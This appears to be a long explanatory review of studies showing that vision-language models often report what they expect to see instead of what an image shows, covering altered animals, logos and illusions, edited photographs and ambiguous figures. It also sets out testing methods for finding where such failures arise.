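Random shapes have no usual answer, so they can't show what happens when a picture contradicts a strong expectation. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by showing models altered versions of familiar things and asking neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They made the animals and logos with image generators, rejecting poor results by hand, and drew the rest with programs. The table gives the average accuracy of five models: Gemini 2.5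 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Subject | Change | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.12% |
| Car and shoe logos | An altered element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 207 | 6.13% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.25% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.26% |
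| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44% |

Vo and colleagues report an overall average of 17.05%, which includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where the models scored about 50%. Without those questions, the average is 11.4%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark.

All five models had scored 100% on unaltered pictures. That shows they knew the subjects, but not that they could count the details, because a model can recognise a dog and answer from memory that it has four legs.

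Across the benchmark, 75.70% of the models' answers matched the usual answer for the unaltered subject. This suggests that the models relied on a language prior, but most of the edits changed the count by exactly one, so a model that counted the legs of a five-legged dog but missed one would also answer "four". Adding dogs with six legs would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that missed one leg would answer "five" and a model that relied on its prior would still answer "four".

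Two further experiments suggest that expectation plays a role. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. When they wrote the subject's name into the picture, for example "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, counting accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. The name doesn't hide any stripes, so difficulty seeing them is unlikely to explain this drop.

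The researchers also asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right for all the original pictures but only 25.11% of the altered ones. A model that always says "yes" would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered pictures, so this result would be hard to interpret without the counting questions, which a bias towards "yes" doesn't affect.

Asking the models to check their answers or rely on the picture alone helped only slightly. Two later models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, showed similar biases. Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B, did better but still averaged only 36.02% accuracy.

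### Parts removed from photographs

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with the opposite change. They removed an expected part from the object in each of 118 photographs, mostly with an AI image editor, and checked every edit by eye. The models had to choose whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

The ten models correctly reported the part as visible 93–98% of the time on the original photographs, but correctly reported it as not visible only 44–75% of the time on the edited ones. The table gives results for four of them.

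| Model | Correct, original photographs | "Clearly visible", edited | "Hard to see", edited | "Not visible", edited (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 51.7% | 0.8% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score of the ten models, but it called a missing part clearly visible less often than any other. Most of its errors were the more cautious answer "hard to see". Qwen 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher, but it said the missing part was clearly visible in more than half of the photographs. For someone using a model to inspect equipment, calling a missing part clearly visible is probably the worse error.

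Neither more reasoning nor image tools improved scores much. GPT-5.2 scored 65.3% with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting, but with so few pictures the difference could be due to chance. Tools for cropping photographs and adjusting contrast raised two models' scores by about 4 to 5 points and did not change a third model's score. One model cropped a picture to the place where an aircraft's horizontal stabiliser should have been, detected that it was missing, and attributed its absence to the crop.

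Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated report from an object detector that had not found the part. Adding the report after the model's first answer raised Qwen 3.5 Plus's score from 48.3% to 73.7%, but most models gained less than 10 points. There may have been some reason to doubt the report, because it stated low confidence and detectors do miss things. The researchers tested two real detectors on the photographs. Even with the most favourable settings, the better one averaged only 65.7% accuracy across originals and edits, while the ten vision-language models averaged 71–85%.

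With 118 pictures, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the study is too small to rank models precisely. The researchers present it only as evidence that the problem exists.

### Hiding or swapping the object in question

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a picture a model needs to pass POPE, a common test of whether models can tell if a named object is in a photograph. They used 300 POPE questions. When they deleted a random 75% of the visual tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% in accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

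Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining tokens could still carry information about the deleted areas. When they blacked out three quarters of the picture itself, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 95% to 77% and LLaVA's from 94% to 76%. Since chance is 50%, each model lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing.

Most of these errors were also reasonable. In a version of the test that added the option "unknown", the same two models correctly answered "no" for at least 95% of the absent objects but found only about 60% of those present. Many of the objects they missed may have been behind the black area.

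#### Why accuracy fell to chance without an image

All seven models scored between 50% and 57% on POPE in the "no image" condition, where the researchers sent a black picture because some models require an image. In the version with an "unknown" option, six of the seven almost never answered "yes" to a black picture. The correct answer to half of the questions is "no", so a model that always says "no" scores 50%. The fall to chance therefore shows that the question text doesn't give the answers away, but it doesn't mean the models were guessing at random.

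On A-OKVQA, by contrast, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options, the models still scored 38–51% with a black picture, well above the 25% expected by chance. A model can often rule out some options using common sense, and it can't just answer "no". The problem is widespread. *DatBench* (2026), a study by the company DatologyAI, found that models can answer up to 70% of the questions in some evaluations without the images. A balanced yes-or-no test avoids this problem only if its questions are as hard to guess as POPE's.

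#### Removing only the queried object

The researchers then took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and edited only the object in question. They blacked it out along its outline, covered it with a black box, or had an image editor replace it with something else. They checked the swaps by hand and kept 117 pictures. The table shows how often each model still said the object was present.

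| Model | Original | Blacked out along its outline | Covered by a box | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The figures for blacked-out objects overstate the failure, because the black area keeps the object's shape. A person who sees a black patch shaped like a baseball glove on a player's hand would also say there is a glove. When a box covers the object and hides its outline, the average "yes" rate falls from 85% to 65%, but a person might still guess what is behind the box from the rest of the scene.

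The swap is the fairest test, because the correct answer is now clearly "no". The models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. A general habit of answering "yes" can't explain this, because the same models wrongly answered "yes" for only 1–12% of the absent objects in the version of POPE with an "unknown" option. Most likely, the models inferred the missing object from the rest of the scene. For example, a model may infer a glove if a bat and a player are still in the picture.

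#### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly the models favoured "yes":

margin = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A margin above zero means that "yes" is more likely than "no". The average margin was 4.56 for the original pictures, 2.20 for objects blacked out along their outline, 1.14 for boxes, 1.05 for swaps and −0.14 for a fully black picture. A margin of 4.56 corresponds to odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes", and 2.20 to about 9 to 1. Blacking out the object along its outline therefore greatly reduced the odds of "yes", but a model that gives its most likely answer would still say "yes".

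A tester with access to these probabilities can detect an edit's effect before the answer changes. If a model adds up the evidence, as Barua and colleagues found, its probabilities should shift before its answer does. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to register the edit.

The option "unknown" made little difference in most conditions. LLaVA and Qwen3-VL-8B never used it, and only InternVL3 used it for the black picture, in 11% of cases. Not choosing "unknown" there isn't necessarily a fault, because "no" is a true answer when the picture is black. When the researchers mixed each photograph with 75% random noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 78%. The researchers scored these replies as errors, so the two models' accuracy fell to 15% and 13%, even though they were appropriately cautious.

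In another test, the researchers asked the models to list the objects in the picture and ranked every token by how likely it was to start the reply. The queried object's median rank was 85 in the original pictures and 458 after the swap. They conclude that the models represent the object only weakly even when it is visible. I don't think the test supports that conclusion, because a list may begin with another object, a number or a word such as "The". The drop after the swap does show that the models responded to the edit.

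### Matched pairs of misleading pictures

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MVI-Bench*, used pairs of whole pictures. Each of the 624 pairs has one multiple-choice question, an ordinary picture, and a similar picture with a misleading feature. The misleading features include reflections in mirrors, partly hidden objects, photographs or paintings of things, and objects that look like something else, such as stools that resemble mushrooms. The measure is the share of accuracy lost:

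sensitivity = |accuracy on ordinary pictures − accuracy on misleading pictures| / accuracy on ordinary pictures

Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 86.54% on the ordinary versions of the mirror pictures and 54.81% on the misleading ones, a drop of 31.73 points, so its sensitivity was 31.73 / 86.54 = 37%. Across all categories, the 18 models had sensitivities between 21% and 49%. GPT-5 Chat had the highest accuracy on the misleading pictures, at 63.78%.

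To test whether better perception would help, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B written descriptions of the misleading pictures. Its own descriptions left its score at 45.99%, but descriptions by GPT-4.1 raised it to 53.85%. This suggests that the smaller model missed details that GPT-4.1, a stronger model, could describe.

The benchmark may exaggerate the effect for two reasons. Chen and colleagues dropped some of the pairs that two small models had answered correctly in both versions, which left a larger share of difficult pairs. They also made 76% of the ordinary pictures by editing, usually to remove the misleading feature, but made none of the misleading pictures that way. A model might therefore respond to signs of editing as well as to the misleading feature.

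In about 4% of cases, a model got the misleading picture right and the ordinary one wrong. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that there were two books on a table, but it had apparently counted two overlapping books as one and a receipt as the other. When the researchers covered the receipt, the model's answer became wrong. The model also answered "two" for the ordinary picture, which had one book. Requiring both answers in a pair to be right removes credit for this kind of luck.

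### Keeping edits from giving the answer away

If all the edited pictures have one answer and all the originals have the other, a model can score well by detecting smudges or other traces of the editing. In Guo and colleagues' test, for example, "not visible" was correct for every edited photograph and for none of the originals. The models could therefore be even worse at noticing a missing part than their scores suggest.

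Both pictures in each pair should be edited, so that a model can't guess the answer just from signs that a picture was edited. To test whether a model notices a fifth leg, the tester can use the same software to add a leg to the dog in one copy and a similar-sized stick to the lawn in the other. The tester should also ask people to count the legs without telling them which version they have. If people shown the same picture disagree, it is unsuitable.

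Image generators can also default to the familiar version of an object. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo, the generator often drew the usual four. A tester who relied on the request instead of checking the picture would mark a correct answer of "four" as wrong.

### Blindness, poor acuity or reliance on context

A common reply to these studies is that the models can see but lack sharp vision or rely too heavily on context. The evidence supports this reply over the claim that they are literally blind. Some models came close to 100% accuracy on the shape tasks when Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues put much more space between the shapes or letters. When models misidentified the circled letter, they often named one next to it, which they would have no reason to do if they couldn't see the circle.

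The encoder also seems to capture the visual information. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoders of two small open models, and the classifiers solved the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. In Vo and colleagues' study, a similar classifier counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. For these tasks, the difficulty seems to arise later, when the model turns the encoded information into an answer.

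Reliance on context explains some of the failures better than poor acuity does. Vo and colleagues found that changing the size of the pictures made little difference, while removing the background more than doubled accuracy. In Lan and colleagues' study, the swapped objects weren't small details, since the models had recognised the originals at least 93% of the time.

Using context is often sensible, but not when the picture clearly contradicts it. A model that reports a missing aircraft part as present would be bad at inspecting aircraft, whether the cause is weak vision or relying too much on how aircraft usually look.

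A tester can separate the two causes by showing the same detail in an unfamiliar setting. For a five-legged dog, the control image could show five plain bars with the same width, spacing and contrast as the legs. If the model miscounts the bars too, the problem is probably acuity or counting. If it counts five bars but says the dog has four legs, the error more likely comes from its expectation about dogs.

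## Using ambiguous figures and altered illusions

Testers can also use two kinds of images based on classic figures from psychology, bistable images such as the duck-rabbit and altered illusions. An altered illusion looks like a famous optical illusion but lacks the illusory effect, so the textbook answer is wrong.

### Why a single reply reveals so little

A model that answers "duck" when shown a blank page has made the duck up. If it gives the same answer for the duck-rabbit drawing, it may have made out the beak or it may have guessed, because "duck" and "rabbit" are both correct. Naming both animals is no stronger evidence of perception, because the drawing has circulated since 1892 and a model may have learned the explanation along with the picture.

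Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, collected 29 bistable images and asked twelve models to choose between the two readings of each. They then rotated the images, changed their brightness and tint, and asked again. Most models strongly preferred one reading, and changing the brightness or tint hardly affected this preference. Rotating the images had a much larger effect.

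A steady preference does not necessarily mean that a model reads the shapes and disregards the colours, as a person would. Most models had similar preferences even when the strongest settings turned the picture into a single flat colour. Nothing in a flat colour favours a duck over a rabbit, so those preferences must have come from the words or the training. Models trained on the same pictures and captions but built on different language models also had almost opposite preferences for some images.

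Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than changes to the image. That holds for brightness and tint, but the evidence is weaker for rotation. On average, changing the prompt or replacing the labels with synonyms had only a mild effect.

### A test in five steps

A tester can make an ambiguous figure much more informative by comparing many answers.

1. Make new figures that the model can't have memorised. An image generator can produce a drawing that shows a duck one way up and a rabbit when turned. Ask people to check that both readings work.
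2. Make matched controls in the same style: a duck alone, a rabbit alone, and a duck and a rabbit side by side.
3. Rotate each figure in steps of a few degrees and ask the same question at every angle.
4. Ask about each picture at least 20 times, in a new conversation each time, and record the share of each answer.
5. Use both a neutral question ("What is in this image?") and a forced choice ("Is this a duck or a rabbit?"). Swap the order of the two animals in half of the forced-choice trials.

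If the answers depend on the figure, the share of "duck" answers should change with the angle, roughly along an S-shaped curve:

P(duck) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − θ₀)/s))

Here θ is the angle, θ₀ is the angle at which both answers are equally likely, and s is how gradually the share changes with the angle. If θ₀ is 10° and s is 5°, the share is 12% at 0°, 50% at 10° and 88% at 20°. For a model that ignores the picture, the share is the same at every angle.

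### New figures that change with rotation

In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine small open models. They used the duck-rabbit and 50 new figures. To get the new figures, they generated 100 candidates and kept the 50 for which GPT-5-nano named a duck at one angle and a rabbit at the other in at least four of five tries.

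The researchers rotated the pictures and measured the probability that the models assigned to each animal. For 37–44 of the 50 new figures, depending on the model, the animal with the highest probability switched at a particular angle. The wording stayed the same and the figures were new, so neither the wording nor a memorised picture can explain the switch. The later results cover only the figures that produced a switch.

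The researchers also asked the models to list every animal in the picture. For the ambiguous figures near the switching angle, the five models from the LLaVA family gave 88–100% of the probability to replies that named one animal. For the controls, which showed a duck and a rabbit side by side, they gave 98% or more to replies that named more than one. So the models could list two animals, but they usually treated the ambiguous figure as a single animal.

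Their answers to "How many objects are in the image?" fit this explanation. The same five models gave "1" a probability of 0.88–0.99 for the ambiguous figures and "2" a probability of 0.87–0.99 for the controls. The models disagreed about another picture, which can be seen as a raven or a bear. Three were less sure that it showed a single object, and these three named both animals with a probability of 0.43–0.51.

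People tend to report one reading of an ambiguous figure at a time, but their perception can switch while they keep looking. The models being tested process a fixed picture and then answer. If repeated trials with the duck-rabbit figure give "duck" 12 times and "rabbit" 8 times, the tester has measured the model's preference, not a switch in what it perceives.

### Hints that need support from the picture

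Takatsuki and colleagues also added hints to the question, such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter." The hints made the suggested animal more likely when the figure was ambiguous, but not when the picture clearly showed the other animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-letter hints raised the probability of the suggested animal to 0.23–0.43 for ambiguous figures, compared with 0.03–0.05 for pictures of only the other animal.

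This is good evidence of grounding, because the same words had different effects on different pictures. A model that only followed the text would have answered "rabbit" for a picture of a duck as well. The result also fits the weighted sum that Barua and colleagues found, because a small contribution from the text can decide the answer when the picture favours neither animal, but not when it clearly shows a duck.

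By the same reasoning, stronger text could still outweigh a clear picture, as misleading captions often do. The hints also caused errors. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was shown a rabbit with the hint "It starts with 'd'", the probability of "rabbit" fell and moved mainly to "deer", "dog" and "donkey". A tester who counted only "duck" answers would miss these errors.

The size of the effect varied across the nine models. In SmolVLM, even the strongest letter hint changed the probability of "rabbit" by less than 0.01. Telling the models "There are two animals" raised the probability of naming several animals to 37–56% in two models but hardly affected three others.

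### Seeing, seeing-as and forced choices

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used the duck-rabbit to distinguish seeing a picture from seeing it as something. Someone who looks at the drawing sees the same lines throughout, but may see them first as a duck and then as a rabbit.

*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) uses this distinction to compare two kinds of question. A neutral question asks the model what it sees, and a forced-choice question makes it say what it sees the picture as. Agate does not claim that the model has experiences.

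The study collected 40 captions for each of 83 figures, 3,320 in total, from one model, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B. With neutral questions, the model clearly favoured one reading for 38 figures. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions named neither reading. One of these was the Necker cube, a wire-frame cube that people can see from above or from below. The model called it "a wireframe drawing of a cube", which is true and arguably the best answer.

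When forced to choose, the model picked a reading for all ten figures. It favoured one reading at least 70% of the time for seven of them and split its answers about evenly for the other three, all Necker cubes. Agate takes this to mean that the model had information about both readings and didn't mention it. But a model that couldn't tell the readings apart would also pick one if the question required it, and random guessing would also produce an even split. A tester can check for this by asking the same question about clear examples of each reading and about a blank page.

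Agate also looked for the two readings in the vision encoder. A sparse autoencoder split the encoder's activity into many features, and Agate chose 15 that responded to each reading, for example 15 for ducks and 15 for rabbits. Both sets were active for 50 of 69 figures, including all 12 versions of the duck-rabbit.

However, the threshold for "active" was low. The rabbit features counted as active if they exceeded their median level in pictures of ducks, so up to half of the plain duck pictures would also count as containing a rabbit. The duck-rabbit result is well above half, but the result for the figure that shows either a vase or two faces (7 of 16) is not.

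Strengthening the rabbit features changed up to 33% of the duck-rabbit captions to rabbit captions. The same method never made the model say "young" or "old" for any of seven versions of a drawing that can be seen as either a young or an old woman. Agate concludes that the choice between readings happens after the vision encoder, in the language model, but notes that the evidence comes from one model and one training run of the autoencoder.

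### Illusions without the illusion

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A model that answers "they are the same size" is right, but it may have recognised the figure and remembered the explanation. A tester can check this by making one of the two circles larger and leaving the surrounding circles unchanged.

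TechRadar's *If ChatGPT can be fooled by this simple optical illusion* describes an example that circulated on Reddit. A user had altered an optical illusion so that one orange circle was clearly smaller, and ChatGPT answered that the circles were "exactly the same size". The journalist argued with ChatGPT for about 15 minutes without changing its answer, but this adds little evidence, because its earlier answers were part of the conversation and may have influenced the later ones. The article attributes the mistake to a reverse image search, but models make the same kind of mistake in experiments without web search.

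In *The Illusion-Illusion*, the psychologist Tomer Ullman (2024) took ten famous illusions and made a version of each without the effect, such as an ordinary duck in place of the duck-rabbit, or lines that really are crooked. He calls these pictures "illusion-illusions" because a system that reports an illusion in them is mistaken.

Of the eight models he tested, the three leading ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision, treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. When he began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the pictures that way. This phrase mislabels the altered pictures, so it tests reliance on the question's text as well as on memory.

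The three models also reported illusions in some of the simple control pictures, which Ullman had included only to check basic ability. He used only ten illusions and scored the replies himself, so the study shows that the problem exists but doesn't reliably measure how often it occurs.

A better test uses every combination of the two features, as the table does for the Ebbinghaus figure. The left circle has the small neighbours, which make it look larger to people. Where the circles differ in size, the left one really is larger.

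| Picture | Model that sees the sizes | Model that recalls the textbook answer | Model that always answers "same" | Model fooled by the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal circles, with neighbours | Same | Same | Same | Left |
| Unequal circles, with neighbours | Left | Same | Same | Left |
| Equal circles alone | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Unequal circles alone | Left | Left | Same | Left |

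The altered figure by itself can't separate the second model from the third. The tester also needs the unequal circles without their neighbours.

### Replications with controls

In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) tested models on all four kinds of picture for 14 illusions. They asked two questions about each picture, such as which circle is bigger and which appears bigger, and counted a model as correct on a picture only if it got both right.

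With the basic prompt, GPT-4o was correct on 21 of 28 genuine illusions and Claude 3.5 on 17. On altered versions of the pictures each model had got right, GPT-4o was correct on 3 of 21 and Claude on none of 17. Almost all the errors were about the actual sizes, lengths or colours.

The controls suggest that GPT-4o and Claude failed for different reasons. GPT-4o's score on the altered pictures rose from 3 to 11 of 21 without the misleading surroundings, so the familiar pattern explains much of its failure. Claude's score rose only from 0 to 2 of 17. Claude may have had trouble seeing the differences or tended to answer "same", so its original score of zero is weak evidence of recall.

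Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same design on a larger scale in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, testing 15 models on 27 illusions. They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as "same?" and "different?", and gave credit only if both answers were right, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original, surroundings removed | Altered, surroundings removed |
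|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.1% across original and altered illusions, but GPT-5 nearly always gave the textbook answer, while Haiku did about equally well on both kinds. The average hides this difference. The models that Vo and colleagues tested also scored about 50% on a set of half original and half altered illusions, which is the score a model would get by always giving the textbook answer.

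Sun and colleagues summarise the effect of the familiar pattern as a ratio:

R = (drop from original to altered, with surroundings) / (drop from original to altered, without surroundings)

For GPT-5, R is 87.3 / 44.3 = 1.97, which they interpret as memory overriding sight. Qwen2.5-VL-3B isn't good at resisting illusions, but its R is only 0.13 because it did badly on the altered pictures without surroundings, which makes the denominator large. Comparing the two altered columns directly is clearer. GPT-5 scored 47.8 points lower with the surroundings than without them, Opus 21.6 lower and Haiku 10.9 lower, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 3.3 higher.

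GPT-5 was right on only about half of the altered pictures even without the surroundings, so memory doesn't explain all its errors. Its accuracy on these pictures fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations became stronger, although a larger difference should be easier to see. These controls may therefore measure something besides perception, such as a preference for certain answers.

Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully had a large effect. On the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64.0 points for the altered pictures but fell by 84.3 points for the originals. Sun and colleagues see the gain as a sign of visual ability that memory had suppressed. But a model that just switched its answers from "same" to "different" would show the same pattern, so the gain is weak evidence that GPT-5 looked more carefully.

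### Results on newer models

A 2026 competition used Sun and colleagues' illusions to look for better methods. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an entry that used small Gemini models, mainly a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Without tools, accuracy was close to perfect on the original illusions and well below chance on the altered ones.

In a further test, the model could draw on the pictures. To check whether a line was straight, it drew a straight reference line at the same height, usually in a suitable place. The target line visibly curved away from the reference, yet the model often still reported that the target was straight, so making the evidence clearer doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

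Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, had more success with Claude Opus 4.6. On a sample of 63 pictures, the model scored 62.75% with a plain prompt and 98.41% with specially edited pictures, tailored prompts and a majority vote over five answers. The team had compared versions of its method on that sample, so the score of 90.48% on the full set of 630 pictures is more reliable. On the full set, the model scored 98.57% on the originals and 82.38% on the altered versions.

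The edits made the task much easier for the model. For the Ebbinghaus figure, software isolated the two circles and laid a mirror image of one over the other, so a visible ring meant the sizes differed. The model only had to notice the ring. The method helps produce correct answers, but the score doesn't measure how well the model compares circles in the unedited picture.

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a normal version, a version with the misleading elements reversed, and a control without them. The models answered 460,800 questions, with extended reasoning on or off.

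When asked for the physical facts, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time, while Haiku gave it 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without. A model that had memorized the explanation of each illusion would also do well, so these results don't show that the models compared the shapes. The study also included control pictures with real differences of 10%, which the models identified 77–100% of the time. But these pictures lacked the misleading surroundings, so it remains unclear whether the models would call the altered Ebbinghaus circles equal.

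The questions about appearance are more informative. Watanabe told the models the true answer and then asked how the picture looked, with questions such as "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" When Sonnet with reasoning named a side, it chose the one that people see as, for example, larger or longer 85% of the time on average. This measure combines the normal and reversed versions, so a model that always chose the same side would score 50%.

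Sonnet's answers therefore depended on the arrangement of the picture. They don't show that the circles look unequal to Sonnet, because a model could see which circle has small neighbours and apply the rule that such circles look larger. Watanabe agrees that the data can't distinguish a human-like effect from learned descriptions of how people see these figures.

Some of the controls reproduced Ullman's finding on these current models. The Kanizsa triangle consists of three notched discs, placed so that people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Turning the notches outward removes the effect, but 90–100% of the models' answers still described a triangle. Likewise, 94–100% of their answers described movement or shimmering in control versions of two figures known for apparent motion, and a spiral in a control version of the Fraser spiral. However, Watanabe tested no people, and some might say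 that three discs form a triangle even without the illusion.

### People also report what they expect

Expectations affect human answers too. Takatsuki and colleagues compare their "It's Easter" hint with a 1993 study by Peter and Susanne Brugger, which found that people's readings of the duck-rabbit depend on the time of year. So it isn't strange for a model to change its reading after a hint, as long as the picture allows both readings.

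People and models don't always have the same expectations. In an earlier experiment by Takashima and colleagues, 70 people judged eight versions of the vase-or-faces figure and favoured the vase when the faces blended into a continuous background. Panagopoulou and colleagues showed the same versions to their models, which did not favour the vase in those cases.

Most people still see one of the equal circles in the Ebbinghaus illusion as smaller even when they are familiar with the figure, as the psychologist Peter Vishton explains in William & Mary's *now which one is bigger*. ChatGPT made nearly the opposite mistake when it denied a real difference, probably because the image matched a familiar explanation.

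People can make the same kind of mistake as ChatGPT. Ullman accepts that someone who knows the illusions might glance at an altered one and say "I know this one", but expects that person to notice the change on a closer look. The human results in Shinozaki and colleagues' study fit this. They tested 52 people on a subset of the pictures, and the most common answer was correct for every altered illusion, though some individuals may have answered incorrectly.

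## Finding out where a failure happened

The probes described so far can show that an answer did not follow the picture, but not why. A wrong answer can arise at four points:

1. The image never arrived.
2. The image arrived, but the relevant detail did not survive shrinking and encoding.
3. The detail reached the language model, but an expectation or some other text outweighed it.
4. The model registered a problem, such as missing evidence, but answered without mentioning it.

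Each fault needs a different remedy. Longer reasoning won't help if the model never received the file, and there is no point improving the encoder when the model already has the detail. The steps in the table run roughly from least to most demanding. The order matters because an early fault can look like a later one.

| Step | Sign to look for | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the billed input tokens with and without the image | No difference | The image never arrived |
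| Enlarge the picture, or crop it to the detail | The answer becomes correct | The detail was too small, or its surroundings misled the model |
| Ask for a plain description before the question | The description includes the detail, but the answer contradicts it | Something outweighed the detail |
| Try open, forced-choice and "cannot tell" formats | The model declines only when the prompt offers that option | The model registered a problem but did not report it |
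| Compare answer probabilities with and without the image | The probabilities shift, but the answer stays the same | The picture had an effect, but too weak a one |
| On open models, read the internal activations | A classifier can recover the detail | The detail survived encoding |

### Checking delivery and size

Developer interfaces report how many input tokens each request used. The tester sends the same question with and without the picture and compares the two counts. For a 400×400 pixel image sent to Claude, the difference should be about 225 tokens. If the difference is zero, the picture never reached the model.

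The token count can also reveal whether an image was shrunk. A 1,400×1,400 photograph should add 50 × 50 = 2,500 tokens on a recent Claude model. If it adds only 625, some software probably halved the width and height first. This doesn't work for recent Gemini models, whose token count doesn't depend on the picture's size. A chat application may not show token counts, but sending a randomly coloured square can still confirm that images reach the model. *OneScene-Bench* shows that models don't reliably report a missing image.

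The next step is to show the detail at higher resolution. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. On V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, raising Qwen's limit from 256 visual tokens to between 1,024 and 2,560 increased its accuracy from 59.2% to 82.7%. On counting questions about Vo and colleagues' altered animals, logos and boards, the same change raised accuracy only from 4.2% to 8.1%. Resolution was therefore the main problem for the small objects, but not for most of the altered pictures.

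Cropping is harder to interpret because it also removes the surroundings, which may have misled the model. To check for this, the tester can send the crop both at its original size and enlarged. If the model is right both times, the surroundings were probably the problem. The tester should also choose the crop by hand, because a model may crop the wrong area. When the models cropped the V\* photographs themselves, Qwen improved from 82.7% to 88.5%, but InternVL, which rarely located the right object, fell from 69.6% to 67.0%.

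### Asking for a description first

In a new conversation, the tester asks the model to describe the image, without mentioning the detail being tested. If the model's description says the dog has five legs, but it answers "four" when asked to count them, then information about the fifth leg reached the model and something else had more influence on the count. A description that leaves out the number of legs proves little, because most descriptions of dogs don't mention it.

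Asking for a box around each leg is more informative. A model can recall the number four from memory, but each box has to point to a place in the picture. Ding and colleagues compared the boxes and the answers for each altered picture and its original:

use = P(answer changes between the two pictures | number of boxes changes)

When a picture contradicted a strong expectation, Qwen's answer followed its own boxes only 10.9% of the time. For example, when a pig was shown with an altered number of legs, the model's boxes reflected the change but its answer did not. A similar measure was 92.2% for photographs with an object removed, so the model usually follows its own boxes when the picture doesn't contradict a strong expectation.

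Qwen got both the number of boxes and the answer wrong in most of its errors on the altered pictures. With the lower token limit, this happened in 69.3% of cases, while in 26.5% it drew the right number of boxes but answered wrongly. But wrong boxes don't prove that the encoder lost the detail, because a model may be bad at drawing boxes.

Giving the model its own boxes before the question can confirm the diagnosis. At the higher token limit, this raised Qwen's accuracy on the altered pictures from 8.1% to 29.8%. The boxes can also cause errors, because Qwen sometimes drew one where an object had been before the edit. In those cases, it correctly said the object was absent 46.7% of the time without the box, but never with it.

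### Narrower questions about the same picture

Fang and colleagues split this step into smaller ones. Their models had to fill in a missing word in a caption, as in the example of women playing soccer while men play volleyball. The test has four stages:

1. Is the right thing in the picture? ("Is soccer being played in the image?")
2. Does the model connect it with the right people? ("Are the women playing soccer?")
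3. Does the model reject the misleading alternative? ("Are the women playing volleyball?")
4. Does the model fill in the right word?

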